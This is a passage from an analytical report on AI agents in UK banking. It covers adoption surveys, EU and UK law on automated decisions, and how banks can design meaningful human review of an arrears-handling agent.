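These are opinions about AI in general, not measurements of what an agent saves, and the people who approved the spending may be inclined to think it worked. A stronger test would compare similar cases with and without the agent, and count the staff time spent on checking, corrections and repeat calls. Repeat calls matter because an agent that halves the length of each call saves no call time if customers have to call twice as often.

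Costs are also hard to estimate. The price of using a given level of AI has fallen sharply, but Mills finds that total spending seems to be rising as firms apply AI to harder work and pay for monitoring and integration. He cites estimates that AI could raise productivity in banking and insurance by up to 30%. Customers would benefit only if firms passed on some of the savings, which Mills warns they may not do.

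The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* (2026) gives a more sceptical account, based on SaaScada's March 2026 survey of 150 people who lead innovation at UK banks. Although 91% believed agentic AI would enable entirely new ways of designing banking services, only 31% were using any type of AI in core operations or decisions. Between 37% and 42% of the banks still relied heavily on manual work for tasks such as standing orders and daily interest. Only 12% of respondents were very confident that their bank could explain its AI-driven decisions to a regulator.

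SaaScada advises banks to modernise their infrastructure before adding AI. It sells core banking systems, so it would benefit if banks followed this advice, but the argument has some force. In its survey, 77% of respondents blamed older systems that restrict access to data, and the same share blamed poor data quality. An agent with no access to recent transactions would misjudge Owen's income however good its language model was.

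The 31% could be consistent with the 86% of firms that use AI in the regulators' survey, because a bank whose staff summarise meetings with an assistant uses AI, but not in a core operation. techUK's production systems could also be real, since a few firms can be well ahead of the rest. The evidence shows that financial firms use agents widely for support work, but it doesn't establish that agents save money once a firm has paid for the supervision.

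Some projects may never have had a good case. In October 2026, the FCA published its observations from firm testing. Its examples of poor practice included building AI tools without a clearly defined need, overstating what the tools could do, and releasing automated customer journeys without enough testing.

### Agents that act for customers

Customers can also use their own agents. Mills points to two US investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, that let customers connect an agent to carry out a trading strategy based on criteria they set. A customer might tell an agent to buy a fund each month and sell part of it if it exceeds a fifth of her savings. Robinhood also lets a customer's agent spend on a credit card.

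If the agent trades without asking each time, the customer is an observer at level 5. Most banks allow their own agents less autonomy than this, and the customer may be much less able to test the system than a bank would be. A badly worded instruction could trigger a series of trades before she looks at her account. A later section covers who is liable when a customer's own agent makes a mistake.

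Payments are at an earlier stage. The ING, Worldline and Mastercard transaction described earlier left final approval with the customer, which makes her an approver at level 4. The completed payment shows that the technical connections work, but not how often an agent would choose the wrong product or how many people would want one to shop for them. In the UK, recent applications to the FCA's AI Lab and its sandbox, where firms can test new products, include several agentic payment pilots, according to Legal 500. Total applications rose by about 50% in a year.

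An agent could look for a better savings rate every week, which few people would do themselves. Mills notes that about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in the UK and that only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. In his example, a customer asks whether she is paying too much for insurance. At first the agent explains her policy and compares alternatives, including what they exclude. Later it might switch her to a better policy within limits she has set.

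Whether a customer gets a better deal depends partly on who provides the agent. A bank has a reason to steer her towards its own products, and a comparison service may earn commission from some providers. Mills thinks an independent agent could protect customers by comparing options consistently and filtering out manipulative prompts, though other companies' systems might manipulate the agent instead.

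Simpler tools already give poor advice. Debt advisers told Mills about people who had first asked a general-purpose AI service and received incorrect information. The advisers then had to guide them back to safer options. An agent with permission to act could have carried out the bad advice before an adviser heard about it.

### How much customers would delegate

Mills commissioned Yonder Consulting to ask 5,026 UK adults with a current or savings account how they felt about AI and money. The online survey took place in April 2026. It described three kinds of service, and respondents rated how likely they would be to use each one if it were available now. Willingness fell as the AI did more:

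| What the AI would do | Would definitely or probably use it |
| --- | --- |
| Review documents and accounts, then make recommendations | 36% |
| Review them and take actions, asking permission each time | 30% |
| Act by itself on preset instructions or goals | 20% |

The drop from 36% to 30% is fairly small, so most people who would accept recommendations seem willing to let the AI act if they can approve each step. Removing that approval has a larger effect, but one adult in five would still consider it, as would 28% of those who already use AI. Mills takes this as a sign that behaviour could change quickly as the technology improves.

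Current behaviour is more cautious. Of the people who manage some part of their own finances, 16% use AI to help, mainly for explanations and comparisons. They use it more for reviewing investments (20%) and managing debt (17%) than for bills and subscriptions (7%). This may be a problem for firms planning to start with routine chores, since people seem to want help most with decisions they find difficult, where mistakes can also cost the most.

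Two other surveys show how much the answers depend on the question. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports a survey by the research company Attest, in which most people would hand over some tasks but few would let AI move their savings or trade investments. Signicat, which sells digital identity services, surveyed 4,050 consumers in nine European markets. *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that only 6% would let AI open a savings account from start to finish. Including people who would want to give final approval, 20% were comfortable with AI applying for a savings account, 15% for a loan and 13% for a mortgage.

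Providers are much keener than consumers. In the same research, 95% of 450 providers planned to support applications from authorised agents, and 83% expected these to bring in a meaningful share of new business within three years. Only 19% of consumers had heard of AI that could act for them, so many were judging a product they had never seen. Their views could change in either direction once they have used an agent or read about an expensive mistake.

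The 20% may overstate how many people would use an agent, since only 13% of adults in Mills's own survey would give an AI tool real-time access to their financial information. An agent that manages someone's money would usually need that access, so some of the people who like the idea would probably refuse when asked to connect their bank account. Safety concerns are one likely reason, since 68% worried about misuse of their data and 67% about a lack of protection if something went wrong. When Yonder asked what would make people more willing to use AI, the most popular answer was clear protection, at 32%, while 24% said nothing would.

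## When a recommendation is in effect the decision

Banks that use agents to support their staff, and customers who want to approve each step, both assume that recommending is different from deciding. A recommendation has no effect on the customer until someone decides to adopt it. In practice this difference can disappear, even if the firm's process chart still shows two separate steps.

One way to tell who decided a case is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if the agent had recommended something else. Suppose the agent in the invented arrears run wrongly recommends no change for Owen, the plasterer, instead of an interest freeze. If an employee reads his file, notices that the £900 from his brother was a loan and gives him the freeze anyway, the employee made the decision. If Owen gets whatever the agent recommended, the agent in effect made it, even if an employee clicked "approve".

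Staff may follow the agent because they have stopped checking its recommendations, or because the bank has given them no time to check. A default can also turn a recommendation into the decision. Suppose the agent makes recommendations on 40,000 files, and each takes effect after two working days unless someone objects. If the bank has 20 reviewers who can each read ten files an hour, they would read 2,800 files in two seven-hour days, or 7%, and the other 37,200 recommendations would take effect unread.

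### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender might hope to avoid this restriction by having software produce a score and an employee sign the refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its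 clients made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that it was, by the following steps:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if the decision rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
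2. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the concept is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
3. SCHUFA produced that probability automatically, by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone.
4. The Wiesbaden court had found that if the score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly.
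5. Producing the score is therefore an automated decision in its own right, where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court applied the "solely automated" condition to the score, which no person had produced. It considered what the bank did only when asking how much the score mattered to the bank's decision. A bank employee's signature on the refusal therefore couldn't exempt the score from Article 22.

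The CJEU also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, the applicant would have no one to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the lender generally wouldn't know the logic behind the score. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

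The judgment doesn't establish how strong the reliance must be. The court used the phrases "draws strongly", "in almost all cases" and "determining role", but gave no percentage. As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding by the Wiesbaden court. A court could reach a different conclusion about a lender that uses scores differently.

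Even a high refusal rate can be hard to interpret. Suppose a lender refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, but 900 of those refused would have failed its own affordability check anyway. The score changed the outcome for at most 50 people, so the lender may hardly draw on it.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single firm. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the argument about a gap in protection depended on that separation. A bank that runs its own arrears agent holds the analysis and has the duty to explain it, so it could argue that the ruling doesn't apply. That argument would be little help if its staff approved recommendations without reading them, because a court could probably find that the bank's own decisions were solely automated without relying on the ruling.

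### What the firm must explain

The CJEU addressed the customer's right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed, however, suggested that her credit was very good.

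The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that a firm might meet the requirement by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. In Owen's case, the bank could tell him that with another £10 a month to spare, he would have received reduced payments instead of an interest freeze.

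A rule engine can produce that comparison easily. The comparison is harder to produce if a language model applies the policy, because its answers can vary between attempts. The bank would then have to test each income several times. A log of everything the agent did wouldn't be enough by itself, since it would resemble the step-by-step description that the court found inadequate. A plausible reason that the model wrote afterwards wouldn't be enough either, unless it matched the procedure the agent had followed.

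Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A bank that bought its agent from a supplier therefore couldn't withhold the information from the regulator or court by citing the supplier's trade secrets.

### The UK test

CJEU rulings made after 2020 don't bind UK courts. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that it isn't retroactive.

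Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. A firm may make significant decisions in this way, but it must tell the customer about them and let her give her views, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

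Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including health data. A solely automated decision can use such data with the customer's explicit consent. Without it, the decision must meet a public-interest condition and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. These rules affect the arrears run because the bank's policy sends customers with signs of serious illness to a specialist. The bank might be free to automate Owen's case but not that of a customer whose letter mentions cancer treatment, and the agent would have to read the letter to detect that the stricter rules apply.

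The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement any further, so firms look to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026. Its updated guidance is still a draft. Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the final version will replace the older guidance and inform a statutory code of practice. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO also sought evidence on AI agents between 8 October and 20 November.

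The draft chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) gives five criteria for a reviewer. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take account of the relevant data.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement, and designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. An arrears run of 40,000 cases could therefore contain 2,800 human decisions, where a reviewer met the criteria, and 37,200 automated ones.

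Under the ICO's draft, a system doesn't make a decision when it automatically applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as a business's rule to accept only certain payment cards. A bank seems to have a weak case for treating its arrears rule engine the same way, even though staff chose the thresholds, because a model first has to interpret Owen's letter and transactions to work out his income.

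The ICO has already applied its approach to recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO engaged with thought their tools supported decisions, but that the evidence indicated the tools were making them. In one case study, a manager can see every candidate's answers and was trained to review every score, but he concentrates on candidates rated green and only glances at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, although he made each one himself.

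A bank can't make up for a lack of human involvement in a decision by offering a review afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision and affects whether the rules on automated decision-making apply, from human intervention, which a customer can request after an automated decision.

### Ranking, selecting and one-sided review

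An agent might only rank the arrears queue, without recommending anything about any account. If staff read every file promptly, the ranking affects little beyond the order of work. But suppose they get through 500 files a day and the agent ranks Owen 30,000th. He waits about 12 weeks (60 working days), while his debt gathers about £250 in interest. The ranking has in effect decided that he gets no help during that time. The ICO's draft lists effects on someone's finances among the signs of a significant decision.

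The ICO accepts ranking in recruitment when the recruiter weighs every candidate's scores and answers and has access to other evidence, such as CVs. Under the same approach, staff would have to reach the customers at the bottom of the arrears queue in time to help them. An Australian transparency rule that takes effect on 10 December 2026 partly avoids the question of whether a recommendation is in effect the decision. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that the rule can cover programs that "make or inform" a decision, but only requires firms to disclose them in their privacy policies.

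An agent that selects the documents a reviewer sees can influence a decision more than one that recommends an outcome. Suppose it gives the reviewer Owen's transactions and invoices but leaves out his letter explaining that the £900 was a loan. The reviewer checks every page, calculates a surplus of £230 and chooses no change. She has full authority and defers to nobody, but she can't know about the loan.

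Whether the agent in effect decided Owen's case depends on whether the reviewer could easily open the full file and had reason to. If neither was true, her review probably fails the ICO's criterion about relevant data. The bank can't use an agreement rate to check this, because the agent made no recommendation for her to accept. It could instead give a second reviewer the complete file for a sample of cases and count how often the outcome changes.

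In lending, a firm might have underwriters check every refusal its agent recommends but let approvals pass automatically, so the agent decides the approvals. The Act's wording suggests that approvals need safeguards too, although the lender may believe they don't. Its rules for law-enforcement bodies cover decisions with an "adverse" effect, while the general rules omit that word. A loan agreement has legal effects, and an unaffordable loan can do more harm than a refusal.

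The automatic outcome may not look like an approval. In the arrears run, a bank might well let "no change" pass without review because nothing happens to the account. Owen would get this outcome if the agent counted his brother's loan as income. The refusals in the lending example could also be automated in practice, if underwriters treat them as the manager treated his red candidates.

### When staff agree 99% of the time

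The hardest case is an agent whose recommendations are right 99% of the time, so staff follow them 99% of the time. This high agreement doesn't prove that staff are deferring to the agent, because two careful people working independently will nearly always get the same total when they add up the same column of figures.

Suppose the agent is wrong on 400 of the 40,000 accounts. Two teams of reviewers each change 400 recommendations, so both agree with the agent 99% of the time. The careful team finds all the errors. The deferential team changes 400 recommendations more or less at random, so it would happen to correct about four errors. If every account has one right outcome, the results are very different:

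| | Careful team | Deferential team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations followed | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 400 | 4 |
| Right recommendations changed | 0 | 396 |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 0 | 792 |

The deferential team leaves nearly twice as many wrong outcomes as the agent would have produced alone. To tell the teams apart, the bank needs to know how often staff agree with the agent when it is wrong. An ordinary random sample of 200 cases would provide little evidence of this because it would contain only about two errors. The bank could instead plant 100 wrong recommendations in the queue and withdraw them before they take effect. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since a reviewer who spots an absurd income figure might still miss the £900 loan.

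Another test is to have some staff decide cases before they see the recommendation. If they reach the agent's answer 98% of the time on their own, deference can explain very little of the 99%. If they reach it only 80% of the time, the recommendation is changing many of their answers. That could be an improvement if the agent detects things they miss, so the bank would also need to check which answers were right.

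An update to the agent can provide similar evidence. Suppose the new version gives different recommendations for 1,000 accounts that staff have already reviewed, although the files and policy are the same. If staff accepted nearly all the old recommendations and also accept nearly all the new ones, they must have accepted at least one wrong recommendation for nearly every account.

Records of which documents reviewers opened also help show whether they checked a case. A reviewer who never opened Owen's letter can't have checked whether the £900 was a loan. A quick approval proves little, because some cases are easy. The ICO's draft also advises firms to monitor how often reviewers change automated decisions after customers challenge them. Frequent changes suggest a problem with the system, but infrequent changes are only weak evidence that it works well, since the second reviewer may also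 defer to it and many customers never complain.

The two legal tests could treat an accurate agent differently. Under the ICO's draft criteria, staff who properly review every case are meaningfully involved, however often they agree with the agent. SCHUFA is less clear, because the CJEU relied on how often a low score led to refusal. The better reading is probably that a lender doesn't "draw strongly" on a score if it would have reached the same result without the score, but the court didn't say so.

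If the tests show that staff defer to the agent, the bank could make them check properly, or it could treat the decisions as automated and apply the safeguards. The ICO gives employers the same choice in recruitment. Where the agent is very accurate, the second option may be better for Owen than a nominal review, because the bank would have to tell him the decision was automated and let him ask for a person to look at it.

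## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

A bank that wants its staff to check an agent properly has to decide when they step in, what they see and how long they get. Staff can review the agent's output before it takes effect, monitor the agent while it works, or review only exceptions. These arrangements catch different errors, and a team that does well at one can miss nearly everything another would find.

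### Approval, supervision and exceptions

Mills names three places for a person: approval before action, supervision while a workflow runs, and review by exception. Under approval before action, nothing happens to Owen's account until a reviewer has accepted, changed or rejected the agent's recommendation. A supervisor instead watches the run as a whole and can pause it. Under review by exception, staff see only the cases that a rule or the agent has picked out, and the rest go through. In the invented arrears run, the three would need roughly the following:

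| | Approval before action | Supervision during a run | Review by exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Minutes for every account | Full attention for 90 minutes | More minutes per account, but for fewer accounts |
| Information | The whole file, the policy and the agent's reasons | Running totals and the totals from earlier runs | The whole file and the reason for the flag |
| Authority | To change the outcome | To pause the run without asking anyone | To change the outcome and get the rule changed |
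| Record of challenge | What the reviewer changed, and why | What looked wrong, and when she acted | What she changed, and whether the flag was useful |

The agent finishes about 440 accounts a minute, too many for a supervisor to read, but she can watch the totals. Suppose 20% of customers got an interest freeze in earlier runs, and ten minutes into this one the share is only 5%. She may not know why, but she can stop the agent with more than 35,000 accounts still to go. If she first needs 15 minutes to find a manager, the agent will work through another 6,700. But she wouldn't notice the wrong recommendation for Owen, because a single error doesn't visibly change a total.

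A reviewer who approves cases one at a time can find the mistake in Owen's file but may not realise that the agent has made the same mistake elsewhere. This is the main reason for reviewers to record why they challenge a recommendation. If she only changes "no change" to "interest freeze", the bank learns that she disagreed but not why. If she also writes that the agent counted a relative's loan as income, a colleague can search the run for similar transfers and perhaps find 200 more accounts to check.

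### How long a proper check takes

The reviewers in the previous section read ten files an hour, or one every six minutes. A full check of a file like Owen's would probably take longer, perhaps 12 minutes: three for the letter and invoices, five for six months of transactions, two for the policy and the sums, and two for the reviewer to write down her reasons.

At 12 minutes each, 40,000 accounts take 8,000 hours to review. If a reviewer has six working hours a day after breaks, meetings and training, she can check 30 accounts. A team of 20 can check 600 a day, or 1.5% of the total, and would need 67 working days to review what the agent did in 90 minutes.

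Suppose the bank tells the same team to clear the whole run in one day. They have 120 hours between them, or about 11 seconds an account, which is long enough to read the recommendation and a one-sentence reason. If the agent has counted the loan as income, the reason will be that Owen has £230 a month to spare, which covers his minimum payment of £140. The recommendation follows from the reason, so the reviewer approves it. Even if she is sceptical, well trained and free to disagree, she won't have time to get to the letter.

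The bank could hire more people. It would need 1,334 reviewers to check everything in a day, or 67 to do it in four weeks. If reviewers cost £25 an hour, the whole job would cost £200,000, or £5 an account, which doesn't seem excessive for a customer who owes £4,800. The agent might still save money, because staff could easily need 40 minutes an account to collect the documents and do the analysis themselves. But the bank would lose the speed, which may have been much of the agent's appeal.

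### The rule that picks the exceptions

Review by exception seems to solve the capacity problem. If the rules flag 2,000 accounts, or 5% of the run, the team can check them in less than four days at 12 minutes each. The flagged accounts are likely to be the difficult ones and may take 25 minutes each, but the team would still finish in seven days.

Reviewers can correct only the errors that reach them. The share of errors that the bank corrects is therefore the share that the rules flag multiplied by the share of flagged errors that reviewers notice. Suppose the agent is wrong on 400 accounts, the rules flag 100 of those, and reviewers notice 80 of the flagged errors. The bank then corrects 20% of the errors. Perfect reviewers would raise this to 25%, still leaving 300 customers with the wrong outcome. A rule that flagged half the errors would raise it to 40%, if reviewers still noticed 80%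 of those flagged.

Such a rule is hard to write because an agent can be wrong without showing any doubt. For example, it might count the brother's £900 as income without any fixed rule flagging the case. The bank could also ask the model how confident it is, but the answer may not help much because it depends on the same reading of the transaction.

The more useful triggers don't rely on the agent's interpretation. For example, code could flag any payment into Owen's account that has no matching invoice, and the £900 has none. But Owen uploaded only some of his invoices, and many self-employed customers would upload none, so this rule might flag thousands of accounts. The bank could shorten the review queue by limiting the rule to payments above a quarter of the customer's average monthly income, which would still catch Owen's loan but miss smaller ones. Staff also have to check a sample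 of the accounts that the rule didn't flag to find out what it misses, and a later section explains how to choose that sample.

The problem is most serious for vulnerable customers. The FCA has warned firms not to rely too heavily on language models to spot signs of vulnerability without suitable testing and safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). In the arrears run, a customer whose letter hints at serious illness should go to a specialist. If the model misses the hint and nothing else triggers a flag, no reviewer will open the letter.

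### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

Even with enough time and the right cases, reviewers may fail to correct an AI because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers have also documented the reverse, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a machine's advice when they would do better to follow it.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the first stage, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. They also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train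 statistical models that predicted who would work hard or repay. A "generic" version took account of gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources. Each made 12 choices between two applicants and earned money according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed. Of these, 460 professionals chose alone, 474 had recommendations from the fair AI and 477 had them from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that the generic AI used gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

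The warning doesn't seem to have made them more sceptical, since they followed the generic AI as much as the others followed the fair one. Neither group followed its AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that they had found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Two summaries from the Commission's policy unit are both accurate but give different impressions of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair.

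Professionals who worked alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those who used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, also favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality.

Advice that people mostly ignore can still reverse the overall result if it consistently favors one side. Suppose people make 1,000 choices between a man and a woman and pick the woman 520 times. If an AI that prefers men changes 40 of those choices from the woman to the man, women win only 480, though nearly everyone could truthfully say they made up their own mind.

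The experiment is good evidence that telling people about a system's flaw isn't enough to make them correct for it, but it can't show how many of a bank's reviewers would find Owen's loan. The participants were real professionals, including 705 who worked in banking and chose between borrowers. But they saw only six characteristics of each applicant, along with the AI's grades, so they had no file in which to find a mistake like the one about the £900. They also had only a few euros at stake, and the AI gave them grades instead of a fluent written explanation, which might be more persuasive.

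In an article from the early days of ChatGPT, The Parliament Magazine described an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked. Most of the professionals made the opposite mistake and trusted a useful system too little, so in both experiments people failed to adjust their trust to the quality of the advice. More studies of real decisions would help, but Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring, find that few studies compare the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by the two together.

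### When review does more good than harm

Reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them, as the deferential team in the previous section did. Let e be the share of the agent's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and h the share of right recommendations that they change to something wrong. The share of wrong outcomes after review is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

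The more accurate an agent is, the fewer of its correct recommendations reviewers can spoil before review adds more errors than it removes. If the agent's error rate is e, and reviewers catch a share c of its errors but spoil a share h of its correct recommendations, review reduces errors only if h is less than ec/(1 − e). For reviewers who catch half of the errors, that limit is about one correct recommendation in 200 when the agent is wrong 1% of the time, and one in 18 when it is wrong 10% of the time.

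Some errors do more harm than others, which this doesn't take into account. If a reviewer gives an interest freeze to a customer who didn't need one, the bank loses some interest. If she denies one to Owen, he will probably keep missing payments. A bank could reasonably accept several unnecessary freezes to prevent one wrongful denial.

There are good reasons to think review can work. The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who took over when an autonomous car was getting into danger, child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice, and the many ChatGPT users who spotted its factual errors. But the driver can see the road without relying on the car's software, and the arrears reviewer may have no such independent view of a case.

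Human judgement also matters where the facts are clear but their meaning isn't. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, studied how people and automated systems work together in credit lending and argues that human judgement is essential in ambiguous cases. If Owen's main customer had just gone out of business, an experienced lender might know roughly how soon a plasterer could replace the work. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed believed they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation. They may be right, but the experiment didn't test this because it gave them no such details to judge. Review seems most likely to help when the reviewer has information that the agent lacked or misread, and has time to use it.

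### What the FCA's examples imply

In its October 2026 examples of good and poor practice, the FCA warns that adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically reduce risk, according to Lewis Silkin. Firms can rely so heavily on manual checks that they feel safe while problems with the model or its governance remain. Good practice, as National Law Review (2026) summarises it, includes meaningful human oversight rather than box-ticking, with clear escalation routes and trained oversight teams. The FCA also wants compliance, risk and audit staff to have the expertise to challenge the use of AI and the authority to intervene, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

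Perhaps most usefully for the arrears run, Mondaq also advises that a firm that depends on a person stepping in to prevent poor outcomes should consider changing the model or the way it uses the model. Suppose the team checks 600 accounts chosen at random, 1.5% of the run, and corrects three in which the agent counted a family loan as income. Those three corrections suggest that about 200 accounts in the whole run have the same error. The bank could take the corrections as proof that review works, even though the check would leave most of the errors in place. Changing the agent so that it asks customers about large transfers from individuals would help with all of them.

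The guidance creates no new rules, and Mondaq notes that it leaves firms to decide what is proportionate. A bank could therefore defend a light check on some accounts, provided it could explain why that was enough. An 11-second check on a file like Owen's would be much harder to defend. Mills likewise thinks a firm that claims a person is "in the loop" will have to specify what that person does, what information she receives, when she can intervene, how the firm records her challenges and how she escalates a case.

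### Changing how staff review

One remedy is to have the reviewer read Owen's file and enter her own recommendation before she sees the agent's. The previous section described this as a test of whether staff were deferring to the agent, but a bank can also make it routine. Because she hasn't seen the agent's figure, she can't anchor on it. The bank should keep both her initial and final answers so it can see whether she switches as soon as the agent disagrees.

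The bank still needs a way to settle disagreements. Suppose the agent is wrong on 1% of accounts, reviewers working alone are wrong on 3%, and their errors are independent. In a day's 600 accounts, they would disagree on about 24. The agent would be right in about 18 and the reviewer in about six, so always siding with the reviewer would make the outcomes worse. A third person should look at all 24, which would add less than an hour of work for each of five colleagues. Some mistakes would still get through, because a confusing file can mislead the agent and the reviewer in the same way.

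Deciding first also takes the full 12 minutes. In a quicker version, the reviewer would judge only the most important fact. She could read any letter from the customer and look at the largest payment into the account in each of the six months, then say whether each payment is income before she sees how the agent labelled it. Owen earned £800 in his worst month, so the largest payment that month is his brother's £900. If this takes four minutes, the team can check 1,800 accounts a day instead of 600. But it wouldn't reveal that the agent had used an old version of the policy.

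Neither version removes the reviewer's own prejudices. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who chose without an AI favoured German applicants, and the fair AI did not change that. A bank that has its staff decide first therefore needs to check their decisions for bias as well as the agent's.

Planted errors can help with boredom and lack of feedback. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who checks 30 accounts a day sees a real error about once every three days, and nobody may tell her if she missed it. The professionals in the follow-up interviews complained about this lack of feedback and asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. If the bank adds one planted error a day and tells the reviewer afterwards whether she caught it, she has something to find and can learn from what she missed. This takes about 3% of her time. But she may come to expect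 errors and start changing correct recommendations, so the bank has to count those changes too.

Rotation might also keep reviewers alert. Staff could spend part of each week deciding cases from scratch, which would maintain the skills they need to challenge the agent. On its own this is probably a weak remedy, since even a fresh reviewer can't read the letter in 11 seconds. Frequent rotation can also prevent reviewers from seeing enough similar cases to recognise a pattern.

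The agent can produce 40,000 recommendations in 90 minutes, but the bank could release 600 a day so that staff have time to check each one in full. The customers at the back of the queue would wait more than 13 weeks for help while interest built up on their debts. The bank could freeze interest for everyone while they wait, which would cost money but remove much of the harm from the delay.

Whichever remedies the bank chooses, it should measure their effect again whenever it updates the agent. The Paypers reports that some firms in the FCA's examples didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Reviewers who have become good at spotting family loans may miss the new version's errors if it handles those loans correctly but misreads invoices.

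### Matching the check to the harm

A bank can focus its reviewers on the cases where a mistake would be hardest to undo, using the kind of risk tiers that Mills expects in retail finance. The idea is also familiar in cyber security. In its account of an FCA review of frontier AI and cyber resilience, Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists human approval for higher-risk actions and limits on a model's permissions as examples of guardrails.

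The bank can easily reverse all four arrears recommendations, because each is an entry in its own system, but some are harder for the customer to reverse. If the bank wrongly gives Owen a freeze, it loses about £90 a month until it notices. If it wrongly leaves his account alone, he might borrow elsewhere at a high rate to keep up his payments, and the bank can't undo that by correcting his balance. For a customer in serious difficulty, "no change" may be the most harmful mistake, even though it looks like the safest recommendation.

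Suppose the bank divides the run as follows:

| Recommendation and circumstances | Accounts | Check before it takes effect | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change, with one missed payment and no new documents | 18,000 | None, apart from a sample | 0 |
| No change, with several missed payments or new documents | 6,000 | Full check, 12 minutes | 1,200 |
| Reduced payments or an interest freeze | 14,000 | Short check of letters and largest payments, 4 minutes | 933 |
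| Referral to a specialist | 2,000 | None, because a specialist contacts the customer anyway | 0 |

The checks take about 2,130 hours, so the team of 20 would finish in 18 working days instead of 67. The bank would have to accept that no person had decided the outcome for the 18,000 accounts in the top row, and apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. It should also look at any of those accounts again if the customer misses another payment, because an outcome that was easy to correct in the first week may no longer be easy to correct after three months.

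Some customers in the top row will have lost their jobs last week and told nobody. A reviewer could not learn this from the file, however much time she had, so the bank would need to ask the customers.

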